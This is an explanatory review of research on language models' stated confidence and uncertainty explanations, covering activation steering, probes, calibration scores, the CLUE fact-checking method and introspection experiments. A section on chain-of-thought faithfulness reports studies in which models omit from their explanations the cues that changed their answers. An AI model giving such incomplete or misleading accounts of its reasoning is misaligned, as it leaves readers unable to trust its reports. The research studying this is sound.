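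Steering shows that the line break can influence the rating, but not that it normally does. Patching comes closer to showing this. The researchers replaced the answer's tokens with an average taken over 100 other cases, and Gemma's confidence fell to the lowest level. They then restored the original activation at a single position in a single layer. Restoring it at the line break in layer 25 brought back 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring it at the next token brought back none. (Restoring the final colon in the late layers brought back nearly all of it, but this is unsurprising, because the model's output comes directly from that activation.)

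The reverse test left the answer unchanged and replaced only the activation at the line break with an average. This partly disrupted the ratings, so Gemma normally uses something stored there.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the line-break activations store confidence or only the content of the answer by swapping them between questions. Replacing a high-confidence answer's activation with one from a low-confidence answer lowered its rating, and the reverse swap raised the rating of a low-confidence answer. Swaps between two answers with similar confidence had much less effect, though they changed the content just as much.

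### Blocking the routes

Finally, they blocked attention between chosen positions to see which way the information travels. For this they used a shorter prompt that asks for a digit from 0 to 9:

| Blocked route | Share of ratings that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| From the question and answer to the final colon | About 10%, the same as for an irrelevant route | None |
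| From the line break to the final colon | About 21% | 30–36 |
| From the answer to the line break | About 20% | 22–28 |

So information about confidence seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the colon. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't compute confidence from scratch at the colon.

The results were less clear for the longer prompt, which has more than a hundred tokens between the line break and the colon. Blocking the direct route between the two had no effect, presumably because the information can also travel through the tokens in between. When Kumaran and colleagues stopped every later token from attending to the answer, 70% of the ratings changed, and 40% still changed when they let only the line break attend to it. A good deal of the information about the answer must therefore reach the colon without going through the line break. Some of the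 tokens in between belong to the request, so part of the confidence might be computed there, after the request begins. The researchers rule out computation at the colon, but their blocking results don't rule it out at these earlier tokens. They describe storage at the line break as the dominant route but not the only one.

### More than the log-probabilities

Kumaran and colleagues tried to predict Gemma's ratings to find out what the stored confidence consists of. They summarized the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens in six ways, including the mean, the minimum and the value for the first token. These summaries together explained 10% of the variance in the ratings. Adding the layer 40 activation at the line break explained another 38%.

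The same paper reports that a linear probe on line-break activations explains about 75% of the variance. (A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, with weights chosen to predict something.) This seems to conflict with the 38% figure, and the paper doesn't reconcile them. Part of the gap arises because the 38% counts only what the activation adds to the log-probabilities. But the log-probabilities explain only 10% in total, so the two together reach 48%, still far short of 75%. The rest of the gap probably comes from the fitting method. An activation has thousands of numbers and there were only 3,000 cases, so a regression can easily fit noise, and a penalty on large weights limits this. The analysis behind the 38% used one fixed penalty, while the analysis behind the 75% used a penalty chosen for how well it worked, though at a different position. If so, 38% is a conservative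 figure. Either way, the log-probabilities account for only a small part of Gemma's stated confidence.

Another result also suggests that stated confidence doesn't simply repeat the probabilities for the answer's first token. The model produces those probabilities from the activation at the last token before the answer. If the confidence rating simply repeated them, changing that activation should change the rating, but steering, patching and averaging it all had no effect.

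Gemma's stated confidence is no better than its average log-probability at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, although Kumaran and colleagues call the stored confidence a richer evaluation than the log-probabilities. When a random correct answer is compared with a random wrong one, the stated confidence is higher for the correct answer about 71% of the time, not counting ties, and the average log-probability is higher for it about 75% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

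### How far the result extends

The main experiments used answers of a few tokens and told Gemma not to reason before giving its rating. The pattern also appeared with a 0–100 scale, with math and multiple-choice questions, and in the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, restoring and swapping the line-break activation still changed the stated confidence, but replacing it with an average had no effect. The confidence could be predicted from activations throughout the later part of the reasoning, so the model probably had other copies to use. For long answers, the model may not store its confidence in a single place.

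The claim that confidence arises automatically while a model answers also goes slightly beyond the experiment. Gemma was reading an answer that the prompt's opening line identified as its own earlier one. When Gemma first wrote that answer, the prompt was different and already contained the confidence instructions. The experiment shows that confidence is present before the model reads a request for it, but not whether this also happens when a model is simply answering a question, with no mention of an earlier answer.

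Experiments like these require access to a model's activations, so outside researchers can't repeat them on the leading commercial systems.

### A separate signal for accuracy

Miao and Ungar (2026) reach a less favorable conclusion about stated confidence in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They studied three families of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In one prompt, they asked a model only to solve a problem. In another, they told it not to try the problem, but to rate its chance of solving it. They also had the model attempt each problem 50 times and counted how often it was right.

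They then trained one linear probe to predict how often the model would be right from its activations on the first prompt, and another to predict the confidence it would state from its activations on the second. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variance on new questions, and the second up to 85%. So the activations contained useful information about accuracy even when the model hadn't been asked about its confidence.

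The weights of a probe define a direction in the space of possible activations. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures their similarity, and is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine between the two probes stayed below 0.04 in every layer. This is weak evidence, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles. Miao and Ungar therefore removed from the activations the ten directions that best predicted accuracy. A probe for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its predictive power. Removing the ten best directions for stated confidence left 72% to 96% of the predictive power for accuracy. This suggests that the two kinds of information are mostly separate.

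The angle depends on the method. When Miao and Ungar subtracted average activations instead of training probes, the cosine between the confidence and accuracy directions reached 0.26 if the model only had to rate its confidence. If it had to give both a rating and a solution, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, so the direction for higher confidence pointed partly towards lower accuracy. They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving the problem interferes with judging it. But their prompt puts the rating request first, and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so the effect must come from the request for both tasks or from whatever the model computes while processing it.

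Steering also changed these models' stated confidence. It moved Mistral-7B's average stated confidence on math problems from 65% to anywhere between 23% and 99%. The model wasn't solving the problems in that run, so steering didn't make them easier or harder for it.

Miao and Ungar used this to correct the stated confidence. For each problem, they used the accuracy probe to estimate the model's chance of being right, then steered the model by the amount that should make it state that chance. On math problems, the calibration error fell from 35.1 to 3.3 percentage points for Mistral, from 14.9 to 3.7 for Llama and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. This shows that the accuracy information in the activations is good enough to calibrate with. The method seems roundabout as a product feature, because a developer who has the probe's estimate could show that instead of the model's own statement.

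### Parts of the model that raise confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that make its stated confidence too high. Two 3-billion-parameter models answered questions and then rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. The researchers took wrong answers that the model had rated confidently and replaced each one in the conversation with the correct answer. In some cases the model's confidence fell sharply, and the researchers traced which connections between the model's parts were responsible.

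Removing 3,000 of the model's connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of its preference for high numbers over low ones in these cases. Most of the important parts were in the middle and late layers, and they were largely the same for different sets of questions.

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether these parts respond to correctness. For instance, one question asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, and the model had answered "architect". They substituted other answers and measured how much the preference for high numbers fell on average:

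| Substituted answer | Example | Fall in the preference for high numbers |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | Politician | 8.50 |
| The correct answer in other words | Political leader | 8.24 |
| A plausible wrong answer | Priest | 7.71 |
| An unrelated phrase | Board game | 8.68 |

All four had nearly the same effect. The model was confident in its own answer and lost confidence in anything else, right or wrong.

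This pattern would also appear if the model were accurately reporting a mistaken belief, since someone who firmly believes that Feilden was an architect should doubt both "politician" and "priest". The researchers had also chosen cases in which the correct answer lowered the model's confidence, so these cases couldn't show the correct answer raising it. In another group of cases, the correct answer did raise the model's confidence, and none of the ten most important parts were among the original ten.

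Steering the ten most important parts reduced the calibration error. On one set of trivia questions, it fell from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama. But Platt scaling, a standard method that fits a curve to correct the stated numbers, had a lower error in all four published comparisons, and it doesn't change anything inside the model. Zhao and colleagues say they weren't trying to beat such methods and see the improvement as further evidence that they found the right parts.

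This is limited evidence, because a calibration error can fall without the confidence becoming more informative. When the researchers replaced the activations of Llama's ten parts with averages, the error fell even further, to 0.018. Moderate steering left a higher error, 0.063, but gave a better (lower) Brier score, 0.146 against 0.161. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it also penalizes a model for giving right and wrong answers the same confidence.

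### Do these findings conflict?

Kumaran and colleagues describe stated confidence as the result of sophisticated self-evaluation, while Miao and Ungar describe it as a failure to report what the model's activations contain. Both could be right, because stated confidence can accurately report an internal state that is a poor predictor of whether the answer is correct.

For example, suppose a model has an internal state that measures how familiar an answer seems, and its stated confidence copies that state. When asked for the capital of Australia, the model answers "Sydney". That answer is familiar, so the state is high and the model says it is 90% sure. Elsewhere, its activations contain a sign that it often gets this question wrong, but the stated confidence doesn't use it. Steering the familiarity state would change the stated number, and swapping the state between questions would transfer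 the stated confidence with it, as in the experiments on Gemma. A probe for accuracy would point in a different direction from a probe for stated confidence, as in Miao and Ungar's experiments. The model's confidence would fall if someone replaced "Sydney" with either "Canberra" or "Perth", as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

The studies don't conflict, because Miao and Ungar's probe predicted stated confidence well from the model's internal state, and Gemma's stored confidence tracked correctness only moderately. The steering direction in Gemma came entirely from correct answers, so stated confidence can vary when correctness doesn't.

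The tasks differed as well. Gemma rated a finished answer, whereas Miao and Ungar's models estimated whether they could solve a problem they hadn't tried. Someone may be poor at predicting how they will do on an exam but much better at judging a finished answer. The models also differed in size, and the smaller ones may have been less able to evaluate themselves. A direct comparison would use one model and one set of finished answers, and test whether the direction that changes the stated confidence also separates right answers from wrong ones.

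### Scoring the match between words and internal confidence

These experiments mostly ask for a number or a category. Usually a model just answers, and its wording expresses more or less confidence. For such answers, researchers can use the faithful-calibration score, which is one minus the average gap between decisiveness and internal confidence. Take the sentence "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961". It makes two claims. Suppose the wording has a decisiveness of 1.00 for the first and 0.50 for the second, and the internal confidence is 1.00 and 0.90. Then

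$$F = 1 - \frac{|1.00-1.00| + |0.50-0.90|}{2} = 0.80$$

The model loses points for hedging about a year it was nearly sure of.

*MetaFaith* measured this for 16 models on ten datasets. Another language model split each response into claims and rated how decisive each one was. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at about 0.67, so they are usable but noisy. How readers understand a phrase like "possibly" is a separate question. To measure internal confidence, the researchers had the tested model answer the same question 20 more times and checked how many of the new responses supported the claim. If 12 support it, 4 contradict it and 4 are unclear, each unclear response counts as half, and the internal confidence is 14/20, or 0.70.

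A model that is nearly always sure could get a high score by never hedging. *MetaFaith* prevents this by averaging the scores separately at ten levels of internal confidence and giving each level equal weight. Without special instructions, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. A model that stated everything flatly would get about 0.5, since each score would then equal its internal confidence, which averages 0.5 over the ten levels. The models behaved roughly this way, often writing with full decisiveness even when their repeated answers disagreed.

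Asking the models to express uncertainty raised their averages to between 0.50 and 0.62. The gains were mostly 0.2 or less, and the exact wording of the request mattered little. These results use the best of the tested prompts for each dataset, so someone who had to choose a prompt in advance would probably gain less.

A model that chose its decisiveness at random would average about 0.67 on this score, and one that gave every claim a decisiveness of exactly 0.5 would average 0.75. Both averages are higher than that of any model tested, even though the wording in both cases would be unrelated to the model's internal confidence. A higher score is therefore not enough to show that a model hedges in the right places. *MetaFaith* also reports that, across datasets, average decisiveness and average internal confidence had a significant positive correlation for only two of the 16 models.

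Methods that aim to match confidence to accuracy didn't solve the problem, and two of them lowered GPT-4o-Mini's score on one trivia dataset from 0.57 to 0.13 and 0.21. *MetaFaith*'s own method has a language model write instructions that encourage the answering model to reflect on its confidence. It improved scores by up to 61% in relative terms, and human judges preferred the resulting answers in 83% of comparisons.

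### Does a model have its own vocabulary of doubt?

A model might use hedges consistently but not in the way people do. If it wrote "perhaps" whenever its internal confidence was about 0.9, it would score badly by human standards, but a reader who knew this pattern could still infer its confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models use hedges this consistently. They studied 13 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. For each phrase, they averaged the model's internal confidence, again measured from repeated answers, over all the sentences that contained the phrase.

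Within a dataset, a phrase's average internal confidence predicted the internal confidence behind new uses of the phrase with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16. When the researchers applied the average from one dataset to another, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. A dictionary made from trivia questions would therefore be less reliable for math problems.

Small errors can also be misleading. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest error within a dataset, 0.08, but it also had almost the least variation between phrases. The standard deviation of its phrase averages was about 8% of their mean, compared with a range of 8% to 29% across the models. If "perhaps" and "almost certainly" both go with an internal confidence of about 0.85, a dictionary can be accurate but useless, because every entry is nearly the same.

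Most models did rank their phrases in a similar order from one dataset to the next. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average rank correlation between datasets was 0.86. But Liu and Cohan had counted the absence of any hedge as one of the phrases. Without it, the correlation fell to 0.39, and for Qwen3-32B it fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Much of the apparent order came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For these models, a reader could learn something from whether the model hedges at all, but not much from which hedge it picks. (One small model, Qwen3-1.7B, was an exception and kept its ranking.)

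### Which internal confidence?

All of this assumes that a model has one internal confidence to match, but the measures of it can disagree. Suppose a model says it is 85% sure of an answer, and the measurements come out like this (the figures are invented):

| Measure of internal confidence | Value | Gap from the stated 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of repeated answers that agree | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.60 | 0.25 |
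| Estimate from a probe for accuracy | 0.40 | 0.45 |

By the first measure, the model reports its confidence almost perfectly. By the last, it badly overstates it.

These differences can affect results. In preliminary tests for *MetaFaith*, the alternatives to repeated answers matched the models' decisiveness poorly, so the researchers left them out of the main experiments. This is questionable in a study of whether models' words match their internal confidence, because picking the measure that best matches the words tends to make the models look more faithful. The models scored low anyway, so the main conclusion still holds, but their scores might have been even lower with another measure.

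Each measure also captures something different. Repeated answers show how stable an answer is, but a model can repeat the same misconception 20 times. Token probabilities depend on wording, because a model may split its probability between two phrasings of one answer. A probe for accuracy relies on correctness labels from outside the model, so it shows what someone could learn from the activations, which the model may not use.

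Comparing a model's stated confidence with its internal confidence is informative only if the measure of internal confidence is independent of both the model's words and the correct answers. If we define internal confidence as whatever state produces the statement, such as the activation at Gemma's line break, every statement is a more or less faithful report by definition. If we define it instead as the best available estimate of accuracy, an unfaithful statement is much the same as a badly calibrated one. Of these measures, repeated answers come closest to being independent of both the words and the correct answers.

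An internal state can also reasonably be called confidence if the model acts on it, for example by declining to answer or correcting itself. Kumaran and colleagues cite two related papers from 2026. *Causal evidence that language models use confidence to drive behavior* applied steering to models' decisions about whether to answer. *How LLMs detect and correct their own errors* suggests that the position just after the answer plays a role in noticing mistakes. An activation that affects the stated number, the decision to answer and the detection of errors is better evidence of a general sense of confidence than one that matches any single measure.

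A stated reason can also explain one measure of a model's confidence but not another. Suppose a model's repeated answers vary because the question is ambiguous, but the "85" it writes as its confidence comes from a stored state that the ambiguity barely affects. If the model gives the ambiguity as its reason, that explains why its answers vary but not why it wrote 85.

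## When a language model says why it is unsure, is that the cause?

A language model can easily write a reason for its uncertainty, but that reason may have nothing to do with what made it uncertain. CLUE, a fact-checking method by Sun and colleagues, tries to prevent this by choosing what the explanation should mention before the model writes it. Sun and colleagues also tested whether the explanations mention things that affect the model's uncertainty, which few researchers have done.

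### How fact-checking CLUE writes a reason

The method starts with a claim and two documents. The steps are:

1. Compute the entropy of the model's probabilities for "supports", "refutes" and "neutral".
2. In the model's final layer, find the attention head that matters most for the answer. (Each layer has many heads, and each head carries information between words in its own way.) Read off how strongly this head links the words of one text to the words of another.
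3. Group strongly linked words into pairs of short phrases, with one phrase from each text, and score each pair by the average strength of its links.
4. Have GPT-4o label each pair "agree", "disagree" or "unrelated".
5. Put the three highest-scoring pairs and their labels into the prompt. The model then gives its verdict and explains how the pairs affect its confidence.

With two conflicting trials, one pair might be "shortened colds" and "no effect on duration", labeled "disagree".

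A second variant also steers the model's attention while it writes. In 100 heads, it multiplies the attention on every word outside the chosen phrases by 0.01, then rescales so that the total is still 1. If half of a head's attention was on the chosen phrases, their share rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.005), or about 99%. The researchers chose these heads by switching off each of the model's heads in turn on 300 cases and keeping the 100 that changed the entropy most.

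They compared both variants with a plain prompt asking the model to find three influential pairs itself and explain how the pairs affect its confidence.

The phrase pairs come from a head that matters for the answer, but they may not be what makes the model unsure. The prompt also doesn't include the model's entropy, so a model that is nearly certain gets the same request to explain its uncertainty as one that is undecided between two labels.

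### Inserting a word and measuring the entropy

The test, Entropy-CCT, adapts the Correlational Counterfactual Test, which other researchers designed for explanations of answers. A program inserts a random adjective before a noun or a random adverb before a verb. The model processes the altered text and writes an explanation. The researchers record how much the entropy changed, in either direction, and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. Faithful explanations should mention words that greatly changed the entropy more often than words that barely changed it.

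Here is an invented case with an original entropy of 0.60:

| Inserted word | New entropy | Size of change | Mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "small" | 0.90 | 0.30 | Yes |
| "rarely" | 0.45 | 0.15 | No |
| "annual" | 0.70 | 0.10 | Yes |
| "coastal" | 0.50 | 0.10 | No |
| "loudly" | 0.70 | 0.10 | No |
| "wooden" | 0.55 | 0.05 | No |

The score is the correlation between the last two columns, with "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0:

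$$r = \frac{\bar{\Delta}_{\text{mentioned}} - \bar{\Delta}_{\text{not}}}{s}\sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{mentioned}}\; n_{\text{not}}}{n^2}}$$

Here $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change in each group, $s$ is the standard deviation of all the changes, and the $n$'s count the insertions. The average change is 0.20 for the two mentioned words and 0.10 for the other four, and $s$ is 0.080, so

$$r = \frac{0.20 - 0.10}{0.080}\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 4}{36}} \approx 0.59$$

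The score is zero when the words the explanations mention and the words they leave out have the same average effect. It would be 0.81 if the explanations had mentioned "rarely" instead of "annual".

### Small scores, but better than plain prompting

Sun and colleagues ran the test on three models with 9 to 14 billion parameters and two datasets. HealthVer pairs health claims with extracts from scientific abstracts, and DRUID pairs real-world claims with documents from the web. They used 600 cases from each dataset and 12 insertions per case, which makes 7,200 insertions for every score in this table:

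| Dataset and model | Plain prompt | Phrase pairs in prompt | Phrase pairs and steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthVer, Qwen | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| HealthVer, OLMo | −0.100 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| HealthVer, Gemma | −0.105 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| DRUID, Qwen | −0.080 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| DRUID, OLMo | −0.130 | 0.014 | 0.099 |
| DRUID, Gemma | −0.120 | 0.043 | 0.098 |

With the plain prompt, all six scores were negative, so the explanations tended to mention words that made little difference. Both guided variants reversed this, and steering always scored higher than the other variant.

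The improvement over plain prompting is fairly convincing because it appears in every row, but the guided scores are low. At the best score, 0.102, whether an explanation mentions a word accounts for about 1% of the variation in how much that word changed the entropy. On HealthVer, the guided scores are close to zero, and only Qwen's score with steering is statistically significant. The significance tests treat all 7,200 insertions as independent, although each group of 12 shares a claim, two documents and an original entropy, so the tests probably understate the uncertainty in these scores.

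Sun and colleagues translate each 0.01 of correlation into about one percentage point in how often an explanation mentions an influential word. This assumes the groups they compare are roughly equal in size. If explanations mention only 10% of the inserted words, a correlation of 0.10 means they mention about 13% of the more influential half and 7% of the less influential half, a gap of six points rather than ten.

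Plain prompting sometimes scores above zero. When Qwen got three documents per HealthVer claim instead of two, the plain prompt scored 0.08 and the steered variant 0.13. With two documents and a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the plain prompt scored 0.12 and the steered variant 0.18. The plain prompt on the reasoning model did better than any guided variant in the table. The choice of model may matter as much as the guidance, though this result comes from one model on one dataset.

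The models also left out many of the reasons they were given. In the main experiments, the explanations mentioned at most 44% of the supplied phrase pairs, and OLMo mentioned only 15% on DRUID even with steering. The reasoning model mentioned 67%, but the method hadn't supplied 64% of the pairs in its explanations.

Sun and colleagues inspected 150 of the supplied pairs by hand and found that 35 contained an incomplete or vague phrase, such as "D" for "vitamin D". GPT-4o had mislabeled 21 of the 150, and 13 of those 21 appeared in the explanations. Cases with a mislabeled pair scored 0.020, against 0.033 overall, and they take this as a sign that wrong labels make explanations less faithful. This is plausible, but 21 pairs can come from at most 21 cases, or 252 insertions. With so few insertions, a correlation typically varies by about 0.06 by chance, far more than the difference of 0.013.

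### What the raters preferred

Twelve people ranked the three kinds of explanation, all written by Qwen, for 40 claims. Each person ranked ten sets, for 120 rankings in all. For overall quality, the result for CLUE explanations was almost exactly what chance would produce. Sun and colleagues report that CLUE explanations came first about twice as often as the plain ones, with shares of 68% and 33% for overall quality. These shares add up to about 100%, so the 68% must combine both CLUE variants, and random ranking would put one of those two first 67% of the time. The evidence for CLUE is somewhat better on avoiding redundancy, where the combined share was 76%, and on helpfulness, where it was 73%.

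The steered variant had higher Entropy-CCT scores, but raters placed it slightly lower for overall quality, with an average rank of 1.925 against 1.908 for the variant without steering (lower is better). Sun and colleagues describe this as a mild trade-off between faithfulness and plausibility, and suggest that sticking closely to fragmentary phrases makes the text less natural. The trade-off may exist, but this study is too small to show it. The gap of 0.017 over 120 rankings amounts to two places in total. Raters also agreed very little with one another, with agreement on overall quality between 0.002 and 0.158 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Sun's thesis reports that people found the variant without steering more helpful, but the paper's table puts the steered variant slightly ahead on helpfulness.

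In any case, the rankings measure plausibility, not faithfulness. (A later experiment with 208 people tested whether these explanations help with decisions.)

### Does the test show that the reason is the cause?

Entropy-CCT inserts unrelated words and checks whether the explanations reflect them. It doesn't remove the disagreement between the documents, so it can't show whether that disagreement causes the model's uncertainty. An explanation could do well on this test and still be wrong about the disagreement.

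Whether a word appears in an explanation is also a crude sign of whether the word is important in that explanation. An explanation might include "small" only because it quotes the phrase "a small trial", or it might cite the "limited number of patients" as a reason for doubt without using the word "small". The score also ignores whether a word raised or lowered the model's confidence. In the invented example, "rarely" made the model more confident, but an explanation that wrongly gave "rarely" as a reason for doubt would still raise the score.

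The guided variants might also do better simply because the attention head links influential words more strongly, so those words end up in the prompt. The improvement would then come from the procedure that picks the phrases, and wouldn't show that the model has any insight into its own uncertainty.

A strong link between two phrases in an attention head doesn't prove that the model used that link. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such phrase pairs are faithful to the model, but the results in Sun's thesis are more mixed. Phrase pairs did better than other kinds of highlights on most measures, but single words did better on a measure of how much the model depends on the highlighted text, which removes that text and checks whether the model becomes less confident in its answer. Another study in the thesis found that attention was a poor guide to which part of the supplied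 text a model had used for its answer.

The method also limits the kinds of reason a model can give, because every explanation has to be about phrases that agree, disagree or are unrelated. If both documents contain too little evidence to settle the claim, or the model has never encountered the drug's name, the method still supplies three phrase pairs, and the model has to explain its uncertainty with them. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty can come from insufficient evidence, from gaps in the model's knowledge, or from conflicts between the documents and what the model remembers. They present the method as a first step that covers one important source. This is a reasonable defense of the research, but a reader who sees only the finished explanation can't tell whether conflict was the main cause or just the only kind the system could describe.

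Sun and colleagues also point out that they tested only medium-sized models on English text and didn't compare their explanations with numbers or hedges in real fact-checking work. The method also requires access to the model's internals. GPT-4o isn't essential, since using Qwen to label the pairs lowered the best score only from 0.102 to 0.076.

### Do models report what changed their answers?

Very few other studies seem to have directly tested the reasons a model writes for its uncertainty. Most evidence on whether models can explain themselves is about how they explain their answers.

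A common test adds a cue to the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". If the model answers A without the cue and B with it, researchers check whether its explanation mentions the cue. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) notes that answers can also switch for other reasons, such as randomness. Its cues switched the reasoning models' answers about 10% to 30% of the time, while other reasons switched them about 1% to 5% of the time. With a weak cue, up to half of the switches might have happened anyway, and in those cases the model would be right to leave the cue out of its explanation.

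The scoring can also hide failures. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a score that counts an explanation as a failure only if the answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention the change to the input. If changing the input flips 20 answers out of 1,000 and the model mentions the change in none of those 20 cases, the score is still 0.98. The paper therefore also correlates mentions with the size of the shift in the model's scores, as in the test that Entropy-CCT adapts.

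A cue can change a model's confidence without changing its answer. If the model already favors B at 60%, a professor's opinion that B is correct might raise that to 90%. A test that looks only at changed answers would miss this, so a model that passes may still give false reasons for its confidence. Failing the test is stronger evidence about confidence than passing it, because a cue that changes the answer usually changes the probabilities too. If the model leaves that cue out of its explanation, it has probably left out a cause of its confidence.

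An explanation can leave out a cause and still be true in what it does say. Sun cites work suggesting that a model may fail to mention a cue because a limited computing budget cut its explanation short. But for a reader deciding what to check, an incomplete reason can be as misleading as a false one.

Another approach asks the model to predict what would change its answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained models to do this, then showed them their own earlier responses to questions that contained a cue and asked whether removing the cue would change the answer. Training improved their predictions, although it hadn't included this kind of question. But a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, did about as well or better from the same text. The trained models' success is therefore weak evidence that they use private information about their own computation. They may have learned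 to predict which cues are likely to change the answers of models like them, which could still make their explanations more accurate.

It can also be hard to separate an effect on the explanation from an effect on the answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) proposes an experiment that keeps the answer fixed. The prompt states that the model chose X, then continues "Why did you choose (X)? Because". The researchers change the cue to support a different option but leave X as the stated answer. Any change must then be in the explanation or the computation behind it. The paper notes that this changes both which option the cue names and whether the cue agrees with the answer. For confidence, an experimenter could similarly fix the stated confidence at 45% and vary the content of the documents. A change in the explanation would show that it depends on the documents. The experimenter would have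 to show separately that the model's own confidence depends on them.

### Can a model observe its own processing?

A model might give accurate reasons if it could observe the relevant parts of its computation. To test for this kind of introspection, researchers add the activation pattern for a concept, such as "lightning", to the model's activations and ask whether it notices anything. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tells the model that half of the trials contain an injected "thought" and half are controls. Without controls, a model that always answered "yes" would seem to detect every injection. Naming the concept correctly is stronger evidence than answering "yes", because the model is much less likely to do it by luck.

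*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from such tests that current models have at least a limited, functional form of introspection. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, performed best. The paper also warns that injecting concepts puts a model in a situation unlike any in its training or normal use.

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gave a more detailed account of what a model can report. They looked for activation patterns that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated

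$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation in that layer at position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the activation in the last layer at the same position or a later one. The fraction measures how a small change in the first would affect the second, and the average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual conversion from activations to words gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say. The researchers call the patterns behind these words the J-space.

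Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the same research, describes an experiment in which Claude silently picked a sport and then named it. Before Claude answered, the J-space contained the pattern for "soccer". When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "rugby", Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. So in this case the report came from the internal state the researchers had edited.

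This is good evidence that Claude can report some of what its activations contain, but reporting a thought is different from explaining it. Claude could report that it was thinking of soccer without being able to explain why it had picked soccer. Similarly, a model might accurately report detecting a conflict between two documents but be wrong that the conflict lowered its confidence.

The J-space also seems to cover only part of the computation. According to Anthropic, it accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and the model is less able to report the rest. When the researchers removed the J-space's contents, Claude could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but it could hardly do multi-step reasoning. In another experiment, they showed Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space.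 Claude then said the language was French, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

Choosing among "supports", "refutes" and "neutral" is classification, so much of the computation behind the label probabilities could lie outside the J-space. The model would then have little access to the causes of its own entropy. However, reconciling two conflicting trials may need more than routine classification. Nobody in these studies measured label entropy, though they could have used their own method to test what causes it. If a word like "conflict" appears in the J-space while a model compares two documents, an experimenter could suppress that pattern and see whether the entropy falls. Gurnee and colleagues describe the method as imperfect. Its basic version finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it might detect "conflict" but not "the second trial was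 larger".

### What reasoning traces reveal about doubt

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a trace, before they answer. If the trace includes "but the second trial found no effect", it seems to show the doubt arising. Those words may also affect the confidence the model eventually states, because the trace is part of its input as it continues.

*Read Your Own Mind* (2025) describes two ways a model might arrive at a stated confidence. The model might read a hidden state that already contains its confidence, or it might explore different answers in its trace and base its confidence on what it finds. The trace would be a much better source of reasons in the second case. If the model tries three approaches, gets two different answers and states a low confidence, "I got two different answers" could well be the cause. In the first case, the model already has a confidence, such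 as the signal that Gemma stores right after an answer, and the trace might add reasons to it afterward. A model could also do both.

*SelfReflect* (2025) tested whether 20 models could describe the range of answers they might give to a question. It found that models could do this accurately when the method first sampled several answers. This favors basing stated reasons on answers the model has produced, though those answers show only what the model might say, not why its answers vary.

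*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) finds that reasoning models are better calibrated than comparable models that don't reason. It attributes this to behaviors in the reasoning trace that let a model adjust its confidence as it goes. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* finds that reasoning training alone doesn't make models better at expressing their internal confidence. These findings are compatible because the first is about whether stated confidence matches accuracy, and the second is about whether it matches internal confidence. The second paper also finds that different measures of internal confidence give different results even for the same trace.

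A model can also examine its reasoning after answering. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), a model answers a question, states its confidence, and then gets its reasoning back with a request to reconsider. In one example, the model finds weaknesses in its reasoning and correctly lowers its confidence. Those weaknesses could have caused the drop. But two of the paper's three prompts tell the model to look for flaws, and that instruction might lower its confidence whether or not it finds a real one. If the model was overconfident at first, lowering its confidence because of invented flaws would still improve its calibration. To test this, an experimenter could remove a flaw from the reasoning, repeat the request, and see whether the confidence still falls.

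A model's reasoning trace may be least reliable when the model is unsure, which is when people most want an explanation of its doubt. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) compares the steps that should support an answer, judging by their meaning, with the steps that affect the model's prediction. Answers that depended more on steps outside their apparent support tended to have higher entropy, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.88 across all the models and datasets. This might mean that uncertain models rely on things their reasoning doesn't show. It could also be partly an effect of the measurement, because an uncertain prediction is easier to shift than a nearly certain one.

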